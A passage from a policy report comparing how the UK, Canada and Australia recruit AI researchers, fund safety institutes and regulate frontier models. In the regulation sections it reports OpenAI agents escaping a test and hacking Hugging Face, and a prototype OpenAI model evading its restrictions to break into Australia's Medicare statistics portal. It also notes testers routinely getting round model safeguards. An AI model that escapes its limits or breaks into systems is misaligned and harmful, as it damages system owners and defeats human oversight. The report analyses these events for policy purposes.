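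Canada's share of the world's most elite AI researchers fell from 10 per cent in 2019 to 3 per cent in 2022, according to a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank. Its rank fell from second, behind the United States, to sixth. ISED attributes the decline to other countries adding researchers faster. A fall this large is hard to dismiss, although the ranking can change a lot between editions because it relies on papers at one conference and the elite group is small.

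Canada does much better on another measure. CIFAR (2024) ranked it second in the world for net migration of people with AI skills between 2019 and 2022. Both measures could be right, because Canada admitted many skilled immigrants in those years, and an engineer who can build a chatbot for a bank counts as having AI skills. Canada may have gained thousands of these engineers but had a net loss among the few hundred people who could lead a frontier project.

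### Where graduates and professors go

More than 300 master's and doctoral students graduate from the Canadian institutes each year, but neither CIFAR's figures nor ISED's evaluations include where they go. The best-known Canadian study is older and covers all of science and engineering. Zachary Spicer, Nathan Olmstead and Nicole Goodman used LinkedIn profiles to trace 2015 and 2016 graduates of Toronto, Waterloo and British Columbia. About a quarter were working outside Canada, mostly in the United States, and the share among software engineers was two-thirds.

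Companies also hire professors who would otherwise have taught future students. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities for industry between 2004 and 2018. Students at those universities later founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money. A research chair that keeps a professor teaching may therefore lead to new companies years later, which a survey of current chairholders would miss.

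In Canada, researchers have moved in both directions. Hugo Larochelle led Google's AI research group in Montréal before becoming Mila's scientific director, and CIFAR renewed his chair in May. Joelle Pineau of McGill University, who had led Meta's AI research, joined Cohere in 2025. CIFAR also renewed the chair of Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia, soon after he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that aims to build self-improving AI. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Canada can count Clune as a researcher it kept, but his chair gives the government no say over where the company hires or trains its models.

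### Visas, fellowships and students in the UK

The UK's main route for leading researchers is the Global Talent visa. Applicants do not need a job offer, but they usually need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society or UKRI, unless they have won one of the listed major prizes. Visa holders can settle permanently after three or five years. They can also change employers freely, which suits researchers who may leave a university to start a company.

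At 2025 rates the visa cost £766, but applicants also had to pay a health surcharge of £1,035 a year in advance. For one adult staying five years, the total was

£766 + (5 × £1,035) = £5,941

A couple with two children would have paid about £21,000. Frontier developers can easily cover that for a new employee, but a postdoctoral researcher may not have the money. The UK government has promised to reimburse visa fees for researchers in fields such as AI, and DSIT lists wider eligibility for the Global Talent visa among its achievements.

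| | UK Global Talent visa | Canada Global Talent Stream | Australia National Innovation visa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job offer needed | No | Yes | No, but the government must invite the applicant |
| Status on arrival | Temporary, with a route to settlement | Temporary work permit | Permanent resident |
| Main fees, 2025 rates | £766 plus £1,035 a year for health care | C$1,000 for the employer and C$155 for the worker | Just under A$5,000 |
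| Usual or target time | Up to 8 weeks for endorsement, then about 3 weeks from abroad | About 2 weeks for each of two stages | No fixed time |

The British government also looks for candidates itself. It set up the Global Talent Taskforce in 2025 and doubled its resources in January 2026. The taskforce, whose first priority is AI, now has private sector headhunters, helps people relocate and helps foreign companies open British offices.

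Alongside the taskforce, a £54 million Global Talent Fund pays universities and research institutes to bring in 60 to 80 researchers over five years. This averages £675,000 to £900,000 per researcher, at least twice the average funding for a Canadian chair, though the money can also cover the researcher's team. The fund is open to several fields, so only some of the researchers will work on AI. The UK's Turing AI Fellowships, which support senior researchers at British universities, are more like the Canadian chairs.

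UKRI opened 16 centres for doctoral training in AI in 2019 and announced £117 million for 12 more in 2023. Each centre takes in a group of students every year, who take courses together before specialising. The newer Spärck scholarships will pay tuition and living costs for hundreds of master's students at nine universities. TechGrad offers scholarships and work placements to British undergraduates, starting with up to 350 students in 2026.

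Doctoral students take about four years to train, and by then the best may have had an American job offer for a year or more. But many would rather stay near friends and family, and London has enough AI employers that they often can. The scholarships probably do more to supply these employers with staff than to keep students who are set on leaving.

### The Alan Turing Institute

Britain also has a national institute, but it has been less effective than Mila or Vector at keeping researchers. The Alan Turing Institute opened in London in 2015 and works with universities across the country. Most of the academics involved keep their main jobs at those universities. Critics said the institute took on too many projects and was slow to start working on large language models.

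In December 2024 more than 90 staff at the Alan Turing Institute signed a letter expressing no confidence in its leaders. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the institute to concentrate on defence and national security and suggested that its £100 million government grant depended on reform. Staff then complained to the Charity Commission that the institute was at risk of collapse. Its chief executive, Jean Innes, resigned that September.

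The UK probably lost few leading researchers as a result, since most of the affiliated academics could carry on at their universities. But it became harder for the institute to offer foreign scientists a long-term future. The focus on defence may also limit recruitment, because some of the work is likely to need security clearance, which newcomers to the UK struggle to get.

### Students, immigrants and returnees in Australia

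Australia has nothing on the scale of the CIFAR chairs. Its national science agency, CSIRO, runs the Next Generation Graduates Program, whose AI branch began with A$24.7 million for up to 234 scholarships, or about A$106,000 each. Students work on problems that companies help choose. The program trains people to use AI in Australian industries, few of which would need someone to design a frontier model.

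Australia's National Innovation visa replaced an earlier talent visa in December 2024. It gives people with an exceptional record permanent residence from the start, so they don't depend on one employer. The government puts applicants in critical technologies, including AI, near the front of the queue. But researchers also need a frontier developer to work for, and ambitious ones may still prefer a temporary permit to work in San Francisco.

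Australians returning from overseas don't need a visa, so attracting them depends on offering jobs worth coming back for. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary in the industry department, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that Australians had left Silicon Valley to work for the country's AI Safety Institute, Information Age reported. She also argued that getting foreign companies to train models in Australia would bring more people home.

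The safety institute's recruits are good evidence that interesting public work can attract people, though Wilson did not say how many there were. Her argument about training models in Australia is weaker because engineers can supervise a training run from California. It would be stronger if the government required companies that train models in Australia to base research teams there.

### American visa changes in 2025 and 2026

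In September 2025 Donald Trump imposed a US$100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas for workers outside the United States. American technology companies hire many foreign graduates on these visas. The fee seemed to give the UK, Canada and Australia an opportunity to attract and keep skilled workers, though many of their own citizens can work in the United States without an H-1B. Canadians in many professions can use a separate status under the North American trade agreement, and Australians have the E-3 visa. British citizens have no equivalent, though leading researchers of any nationality can apply for an O-1 visa for extraordinary ability.

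The fee therefore does little to keep Canadian or Australian graduates at home. It matters more for people from India, China and elsewhere who might now study or work in an allied country instead of the United States, but the US$100,000 fee is small compared with what a frontier developer pays a good researcher. In 2026 the United States also began to favour better-paid applicants in the H-1B lottery, which should help the people frontier developers want most. The changes probably lead more ordinary software engineers than frontier researchers to choose other countries.

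Some evidence suggests that American scientists are interested in leaving. Their applications for posts abroad on Nature's jobs site rose 32 per cent in the first three months of 2025 compared with a year earlier, and those for posts in Canada rose 41 per cent. The figures cover every science, and applying for a job takes much less commitment than moving. In 2023 Canada offered 10,000 work permits to holders of American H-1B visas. The permits ran out within two days, which showed that people wanted the option of moving but not how many would use it.

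The Canadian government's C$1.7 billion for attracting talent includes the Canada Impact+ Research Chairs, launched in December 2025 for leading researchers from abroad, according to the University of Waterloo. The June 2026 strategy promised AI workers with a job offer faster entry through the Global Talent Stream and an easier path to permanent residence. Two of Amii's new chairs came from New York University, but they might have moved without any change in American policy.

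While trying to recruit researchers, all three countries have imposed tighter limits or higher fees on foreign students. Canada capped study permits in 2024, then exempted graduate students at public universities in 2026. In 2027 the UK will cut the time most foreign graduates can stay to look for work from two years to 18 months. Australia raised its student visa fee to A$2,000. These policies respond to worries about housing and immigration, but some of the students they deter would have become the researchers the talent schemes are trying to recruit.

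### Do 70 per cent of Canadian AI start-ups leave?

The evidence doesn't support the common claim that about 70 per cent of Canadian AI start-ups move abroad. The Government of Canada's 2026 strategy gives a figure of nearly 70 per cent without a source, and that figure refers to the headquarters of Canadian-led start-ups in general.

The figure appears in a passage about Mila's investment fund, and Mila's *The rise of the Canadian venture scientist*, written with the consultancy Bain, has a similar figure of two-thirds for 2024, limited to "high-potential" start-ups that had raised more than $1 million. The original source is probably a study by Leaders Fund, a Toronto venture capital firm. BetaKit's *Sluggish growth, lost value* reports that Leaders Fund found just over 30 per cent of high-potential Canadian-led start-ups created in 2024 had their headquarters in Canada, and almost half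 had theirs in the United States.

Leaders Fund used a commercial database called Specter to analyse 2,932 companies that had raised at least US$1 million between 2015 and 2024, according to Better Dwelling's *Canadians Leaving To Create Startups Abroad*. The companies were in every sector, not only AI. A company founded in San Francisco by a Canadian who had lived there for ten years would count as Canadian-led, even though the company had never moved.

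The relocation rate can vary widely depending on how many start-ups began abroad. In a hypothetical group of 100 Canadian-led start-ups, 70 have their headquarters abroad. If 50 of those 70 began abroad, then 20 of the 50 that started in Canada left, a relocation rate of 40 per cent. If 65 began abroad, only 5 of the 35 that started in Canada left, or 14 per cent.

The 2024 group may also overrepresent founders who choose America, because a new company had to raise US$1 million quickly to be included, and that is easier in Silicon Valley. A Toronto start-up that took three years to raise that much would not yet appear.

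The study is still worrying. The Deep Dive (2025) reports that Canada's share of new high-potential start-ups across Canada, the United States, the European Union and Israel fell from 4.8 per cent in 2018 to 1.5 per cent in 2024. Some companies did move, including Gumloop, which uses AI to automate office work and left Vancouver for San Francisco after going through Y Combinator, an American programme that invests in start-ups. In January 2026 Y Combinator briefly refused to invest in companies incorporated in Canada, though a company can incorporate in Delaware without moving its staff.

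When asking the government for money, the institutes said that Canadian inventions, "and the talent behind it, frequently leave the country", paNOW reported. The safest conclusion is that most of the new Canadian-led start-ups that raised money quickly in 2024 were based abroad. Nobody has published a reliable relocation rate for AI companies.

### Two readings of Canada's record

Canada arguably paid to keep its scientists and then lost the companies. Element AI, Tenstorrent and the start-up data fit this view. But the scientists may also have attracted foreign laboratories that would otherwise never have come, giving Canadian researchers well-paid work at home.

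Edmonton is the best example of academic researchers attracting a frontier AI company. In 2017 DeepMind chose the city for its first laboratory outside the UK because Sutton and two colleagues, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski, worked at the University of Alberta. Sutton had been DeepMind's first adviser in 2010, and nearly a dozen of the university's graduates had already joined the company. All three professors kept their university posts. "And as a bonus, we get to do it without moving," Sutton said in Amii's *UAlberta Expertise Brings DeepMind Lab to Edmonton*.

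But the 2017 strategy deserves little credit for attracting these laboratories. DeepMind announced its Canadian laboratory in July 2017, four months after the federal budget, and CIFAR named its first chairs only in 2018. Google had started its AI group in Montréal before the strategy. Both companies came for the work of scientists whom Canada had supported for years when neural networks and reinforcement learning were unfashionable. The chairs may have helped to keep existing laboratories or attract later ones.

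Google closed the Edmonton laboratory in 2023 but kept its offices in Montréal and Toronto. A spokesperson told The Logic (*Why DeepMind Alberta won't be part of Google's AI future*) that the site cost more to run because Google did not own the building. Amii's chief executive, Cam Linke, thought the company might have wanted to focus on large language models, which were not the Edmonton team's speciality.

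Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski stayed at the university after the closure, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in 2026. Sutton told Snyder (2023), in *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind*, that the closure was "really worse for them than it is for us". Hemmadi (2025), in *What rose from the ashes of DeepMind Alberta*, concluded that the feared blow to the province's AI ambitions never came. Alex Kearney, a former DeepMind scientist, co-founded Artificial Agency, an Edmonton start-up that makes AI for video games.

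Both accounts can be true, because Google could bring jobs to Montréal while hiring people who would otherwise have started companies there. Separating the effects would require career histories for the institutes' graduates and for everyone who worked in the foreign laboratories. The optimistic account would be more convincing if most of the laboratories' staff came from abroad or had been about to leave Canada, and the pessimistic one if most came from Canadian start-ups and universities and few later founded companies in the country.

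For start-ups, the missing data are where the founders lived when they founded them and where the headquarters and staff were each year afterwards. The institutes can identify their graduates, and Canadian tax records show who still works in the country and who employs them. Statistics Canada could link graduate lists to tax records without publishing anyone's name.

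## Safety institutes and rules for frontier models

A safety institute hires experts into government to test models, whereas research chairs and visas mostly bring them to universities and companies. Some may later start companies nearby, and a developer that wants to hire safety researchers has a reason to open an office where many of them already live. The institute can also offer developers tests they would struggle to run themselves. For example, checking whether a model's answers would help someone make a nerve agent takes people with security clearance.

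Safety institutes can do nearly all of their model testing over the internet. A company in San Francisco can give officials in London access to a new model without moving any employees or chips. An institute may therefore gain its government a good deal of access and influence even if it brings no training runs into the country.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Donald Trump had returned to office a few weeks earlier, and the new name was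 probably easier to defend in Washington.

In 2025 the institute had an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, and it advertised research and engineering jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about US$193,000, roughly an eighth of OpenAI's average stock award per employee. Even so, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical people into government, including Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute can offer such people access to unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single developer can do.

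It also has guaranteed time on the AI Research Resource and gives some of its money to outside researchers. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million from several partners, offers up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Researchers in other countries can apply, so the grants support the field as a whole more than Britain's share of it.

### How the institute tests a model before release

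No law requires a developer to show the institute anything. They agree on access in advance, sometimes through a memorandum of understanding. The developer then gives the institute a nearly finished version of the model, and may switch off some safeguards so that testers can see what the model can do without them. The institute sends its findings to the developer, which decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it anyway.

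The institute and its American counterpart published their first joint test of this kind in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British testers gave the model hacking tasks at several levels of difficulty. It completed 36 per cent of the tasks suited to a cyber security apprentice, compared with 29 per cent for the best earlier model in the comparison. The testers also tried to talk it into giving forbidden answers, and could routinely get round the safeguards they tested. The results came out after Anthropic had released the model.

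Models have improved a lot since then. Two OpenAI tools recently beat the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. A test that every new model passes can no longer show which models are more dangerous, so the institute has to keep building harder tests, which takes a lot of its experts' time.

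The AI Security Institute needs no permission to test open-weight models. It compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American developers stopped cooperating, the institute could still get a rough idea from open models of what the American models could do half a year earlier. That would help it plan defences but would come too late to warn anyone before a release.

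### Seventeen days without new models

This nearly happened in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. In *Britain can't ban its way to AI power*, Dacombe (2026) described the earlier arrangement as a system of patronage that depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspected, of the American government. Politico then reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews.

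Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the newest models, after work with the developers and the US government.

If a new generation of models arrives every four months, as Lionel Tarassenko's estimate implies, 17 days is about 14 per cent of a generation. That is a small loss in research time, but if a company releases a model during those 17 days, the institute loses the opportunity to test it beforehand.

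The hold also showed how access can depend on who owns the developer. The US government could make the same request of Google about a Gemini model that DeepMind's researchers had designed in London. It would have much less leverage over a British-owned company, though it could still threaten the company's supply of American chips.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to do more work that nobody else can interrupt. It already publishes Inspect, free software for testing models, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators use. They suggest it also help set requirements for British firms that check AI systems for hospitals, utilities and other essential services. This is a sensible precaution, but setting standards and advising on procurement would take experts away from testing, which is the work developers value.

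### The Canadian and Australian institutes

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. A small office in the federal industry department coordinates it. In its two research streams, CIFAR funds projects that academics propose, and the National Research Council works on government priorities. Most of the academics therefore stay at their universities. This suits a country with strong university groups, but professors with classes to teach cannot easily make time to test a model the week before its release.

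The June 2026 strategy added C$50 million. The Government of Canada wants the institute to track new risks, do more technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations" of models. It also plans a certification scheme to help Canadians recognise trustworthy AI products. The scheme would mostly affect people buying AI, and a frontier developer could ignore it unless customers started asking for the label.

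The Australian government announced its institute in November 2025 with A$29.9 million in funding, and the institute started work inside the industry department in 2026. Its early job was to advise ministers and existing regulators on what advanced models could do. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year, the entire budget would pay for about 30 people for four years, with nothing left for computing. A team of that size would struggle to test every important model in depth, though the institute has attracted some Australians back from Silicon Valley.

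| | Public money | Staff | Legal powers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | About £66 million a year in 2025; £120 million more in the October 2026 Budget | More than 100 technical staff | None of its own | Regular, by voluntary agreement |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years from 2024; C$50 million more in 2026 | Small central office; researchers mainly at universities and the National Research Council | None | Depends on agreements with companies |
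| Australia | A$29.9 million | Money for perhaps 30 specialists over four years | None yet; a planned regulator would enforce independent checks | Depends on agreements until the planned law takes effect |

At the exchange rates used earlier, the UK's AI Security Institute had a 2025 budget of about US$88 million, while the Canadian institute's original funding averaged about US$7 million a year. *Encryption warning* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, says the UK institute often sees frontier models earlier than comparable countries do. Its larger budget probably explains part of that. The UK also started first, and developers have less reason to spend time on a second or third foreign tester that would look for the same problems.

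### Changes in safety practice and in location

There is good evidence that the British institute has changed what developers do about safety. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its products' safeguards, and that it had fixed some of them. Anthropic wrote that government testers had found a way around its safeguards, which led it to restructure part of the system. These accounts are more credible because they admit specific faults, although companies like to advertise their cooperation with governments. Other testers might have found the same faults later, so the institute's added benefit is probably that the faults were found sooner, along with any harm this prevented.

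OpenAI chose London for its first foreign office before the institute existed. It announced the office in June 2023, when the taskforce was two months old, and emphasised the local talent. DeepMind had by then been training and attracting researchers in the city for more than a decade. In 2024 the institute announced an office of its own in San Francisco, to be closer to the developers and to hire people there.

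Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that a cluster of organisations has grown up around the institute and the Bletchley summit, and they credit it with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year for the economy. They mention the testing company Apollo Research, the think tank GovAI and the AI firm Faculty, but Faculty dates from 2014 and GovAI also existed years before the summit. The jobs figure comes from a 2024 government report on the whole British market for checking AI systems, including firms that do ordinary work such as auditing recruitment software, so the institute can have created only a fraction of those jobs. The Dublin-based consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty in January 2026, so part of the cluster is also passing into foreign ownership.

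Apollo fits the argument much better. It started in London in 2023 and tests frontier models for signs of deception, which is close to the institute's own work. Modern Robotics & A.I. also mentions a US$250 million pledge by Nvidia for AI safety research in the UK. If Nvidia keeps the pledge, the money will be almost three times the institute's 2025 budget. These examples suggest that the institute could help Britain keep safety researchers and the firms that employ them. However, a safety cluster does not need frontier training nearby, because its members can test models trained abroad, for example in Texas.

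The government could publish where the institute's staff go when they leave, which would help show whether the institute adds to the local supply of experts. It would be doing so if most of them joined British start-ups or the London offices of frontier developers. If most moved to California, Britain would be paying to train staff for American companies.

### Britain's postponed frontier law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's planned laws, included a vaguer version of the promise. Ministers then put the bill off, first to 2025 and later by at least another year, partly to avoid a dispute with the Trump administration and partly because they wanted the bill to cover copyright too.

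The delay became harder to defend in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also raised the case of Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan. He had taken a global lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, which Onwurah called "a clear conflict of interest". A government that relies on companies' goodwill should be especially careful about such appointments, since it has few other ways of getting what it wants.

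In October the government tried a more limited approach, tabling a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which deals mainly with attacks on essential services. Smith (2026) explains in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose penalties. Smith mainly objects that the government introduced the clause so late that Parliament had about one day to examine it, which is a fair criticism given how wide the power is.

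A month later the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the British system. Ministers had no statutory right to see a model before release, companies had no general duty to report incidents, and nobody could stop a release when the institute and the developer disagreed about its safety. The committee wanted targeted laws and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. It also conceded that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction.

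Reynolds rejected a new frontier law on 6 December. He told the BBC that if Britain regulated, it might find it had "lost access to the frontier models", and that no country could pass such a law alone. The Guardian reported that officials also feared regulation could end the institute's early access. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

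Both sides have a case, because a company may refuse access for its own reasons or on orders from Washington. A British law would help in the first situation, since a developer that wanted to avoid an embarrassing test might cooperate rather than lose British customers. In the second, the developer would have to disobey one of the two governments, and it would almost certainly keep the model out of Britain. Washington ordered the September hold even though no British law required access. Keeping access voluntary therefore does not protect it as well as Reynolds implies.

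There is some evidence on how regulation affects the supply of models. Smith cites research by GovAI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. Smith blames regulatory friction. But the UK has no general AI law, so its 7 per cent must come from something else, such as data protection rules or companies' habit of launching at home first. If the EU's AI Act explained the whole difference between the two figures, a similar British law would affect about

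11 − 7 = 4 releases in every 100

and the Act probably explains only part of it, since the EU also has stricter rules for large online platforms. A few of those releases could matter a great deal to a bank or a hospital defending itself against hackers. They would have little effect on where developers build their models.

Ministers could still legislate. Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government is still consulting on a bill about AI agents that escape human control, the Financial Times reported. A power that ministers may use when a model threatens essential services is also compatible with Reynolds's refusal to require a test before every release. But more than two years of promises and postponements may deter a company planning a research centre in London more than a moderate law with clear terms would.

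### Canada after the AI and Data Act

Canada came closer to passing a law. In June 2022, Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of a larger privacy bill. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and the government later proposed adding duties for general-purpose models. The most serious offences could have brought fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and had Parliament suspended.

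While Parliament was debating the bill, the government asked companies to sign a voluntary code for advanced generative AI. Cohere signed it. Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, refused, saying Canada should let other countries regulate while it told people to "come build here". Cohere had more to gain from a recognised standard because it sells to banks and governments, which want reassurance about safety, while Shopify mainly uses AI in its products.

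Mark Carney's government has not revived the act. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said in 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. In its 2026 strategy, the government promises new privacy and online safety laws, with rules on deepfakes and chatbots, but it does not propose a licence or compulsory test for frontier models. Canada therefore has no special legal obstacle to frontier training. It also had none when Element AI and Tenstorrent left, so the lack of one is unlikely to be enough to keep companies.

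The strategy does argue for some regulation, on the grounds that people will not use technology they distrust. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI in a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, and half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Safety rules that people believed in could increase the number of Canadian customers. But that would give a developer that sells worldwide more reason to offer its model in Canada than to build it there.

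### The Medicare portal breach

Australia has changed course more sharply than the UK or Canada. In September 2024 its government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk and general-purpose AI, including testing and human oversight. It dropped them in the National AI Plan of December 2025, relying instead on existing laws and the new safety institute. Business groups had argued that new rules would discourage investment.

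On 18 June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model still in training got round its restrictions and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for health statistics. It reached a section that held private files, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing that officials in Canberra were also slow.

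Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, accepted that the direct effects were minor, and the information the model took has since become public. The breach mattered because nobody had told the model to do it, and because it was unclear whether anyone had committed a crime. Hacking offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission. A model is not legally a person, and OpenAI's engineers apparently had not intended it to break in.

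### Australia's planned regulator

On 10 November Albanese announced an AI safety regulator to enforce new national standards. The standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (McGuirk, 2026). Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout a model's development and use, manage serious risks, and promptly report incidents to the government, including behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The government has not set the size of the fines.

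Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could also penalise companies that refuse to let the AI Safety Institute carry out independent checks of their models. Separating testing from enforcement makes sense because developers will be more candid with a technical tester than with an official who can fine them, though they will still worry about what the tester passes on.

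The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the breach, including one to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Prosecutors would have to show that the company was responsible for developing the model, that the model did something harmful, and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. They would not need to find an employee who intended the harm. Convictions would depend largely on what courts consider reasonable in a field where the best methods change every few months.

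The new standards could have required OpenAI to report the breach, unlike the conditions the government proposed in September, which covered only companies that train models in Australia. The wider rule is also better for attracting training, because a developer that must meet the same safety standards wherever it trains can't avoid them by choosing Texas.

Albanese called Australia a "first mover", which is true among the three countries in this report but not worldwide. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Australia's rules could still be tougher than the EU's, particularly if they include criminal penalties.

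The main doubt is whether Australia has enough experts to carry out the plan. The government set the institute's budget when it expected the institute to be an adviser, and the new job is much larger. Prins Ralston, the chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" If the institute can test only a few models a year, developers will either get a superficial check or have to wait, which would delay Australian customers' access to new models.

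### Company responses

OpenAI apologised for the breach and admitted that it should have responded better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology to Australian MPs in October and described new internal measures to control rogue agents (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Anthropic appeared before the same parliamentary committee. OpenAI had good reasons to be conciliatory, since it wanted a change in copyright law and was the planned main customer for a very large data centre in Sydney, so its tone in October is a poor guide to how it will respond to a draft law with penalties.

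Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on governments in September to slow frontier development. That same month, the British institute did not have the company's newest model. A developer can sincerely want regulation and still prefer that it come from its own government. That would leave the UK, Canada and Australia with rules written by the US government and whatever access it allowed.

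Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, usually within 15 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters there. The law is fairly light, with fines of at most US$1 million per violation, and the companies have much stronger ties to California than to London, Toronto or Sydney. Even so, their staying suggests that developers will accept reporting duties in a place where they already want to be.

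## Agreements with American companies and with other allies

Governments also make agreements directly with American developers. Most are memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of shared intentions and usually have no legal force. They are quick to write and give ministers something to announce, and some have led to contracts.

### Australia's memorandum with Anthropic

Tim Ayres, Australia's industry minister, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2026. It was the first arrangement under the National AI Plan, according to Ayres and Charlton (2026), in *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*. After a preamble, the text published by the Australian Government (2026) covers four subjects:

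- On safety, Anthropic and Australia's AI Safety Institute plan technical exchanges about new capabilities and risks. Anthropic will also "explore" a larger presence in the country and joint research with universities.
- On the economy, the two sides will use Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude at work, to study mining, farming, health care and finance. Anthropic "welcomes opportunities" to discuss energy planning and will align its operations with the government's expectations of data centres.
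- On supply chains, they will forecast how much infrastructure frontier AI needs in Australia and the region.
- On local industry, Anthropic "intends to take steps" towards giving Australian firms and researchers access to its infrastructure. It will support training for workers and look for uses of its models in the public service.

Anthropic's clearest promise is to follow the expectations for data centres, but those had no legal force when it agreed to them, and the memorandum has none either. The memorandum does not commit Anthropic to train a model in Australia, build anything or show the safety institute a model before release. It also does not mention copyright.

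The government gave little in return, as the memorandum rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grants and regulation. But Anthropic gained an ongoing reason to talk to ministers whose copyright policy it wanted to change.

Anthropic has since leased data centre capacity in Queensland and given Mythos, its most powerful model for cyber security, to the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency. It might well have done both without a memorandum, since it needs capacity in the region and benefits when skilled defenders test its models.

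### The British memoranda

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, signed the first British memorandum with Amodei on 13 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). It was mainly about using Claude in public services. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for jobseekers. Anthropic describes this work as building on the memorandum. But officials had already considered models from several suppliers for an earlier tool, GOV.UK Chat, according to UK Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025), so Anthropic may have won the work on merit.

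Kyle signed a similar memorandum with OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI planned to expand its London office and explore investing in British infrastructure. The UK government called the memorandum voluntary and said it did not affect future procurement decisions. In September 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UK, but it paused the project in April 2026, and the memorandum gave ministers no way to hold the company to it.

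The December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind was more specific. The company promised to set up an automated materials science laboratory in Britain in 2026 and to give British scientists early access to some of its research tools. It is easy to check whether the laboratory has been set up, and a laboratory is hard to move, but it has little to do with where Google trains Gemini.

| Memorandum | Most specific promise | What the government offered | What followed |
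|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Anthropic, April 2026 | Follow the data centre expectations | Cooperation with officials and the safety institute | Queensland lease; Mythos for ASD |
| UK and Anthropic, February 2025 | Explore uses of Claude in public services | Cooperation with departments | Pilot of a GOV.UK assistant |
| UK and OpenAI, July 2025 | Expand the London office, explore infrastructure | Cooperation on public services | Stargate UK, now paused |
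| UK and Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Open an automated laboratory | Research partnership, trials of Gemini in public services | Laboratory due in 2026 |

None of these memoranda is legally binding. They have mostly helped governments use American models, which improves access but makes the countries more dependent on American suppliers. Canada's main memorandum is with a Canadian developer, Cohere, and the country does not appear to have a comparable one with an American frontier company.

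### The US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal

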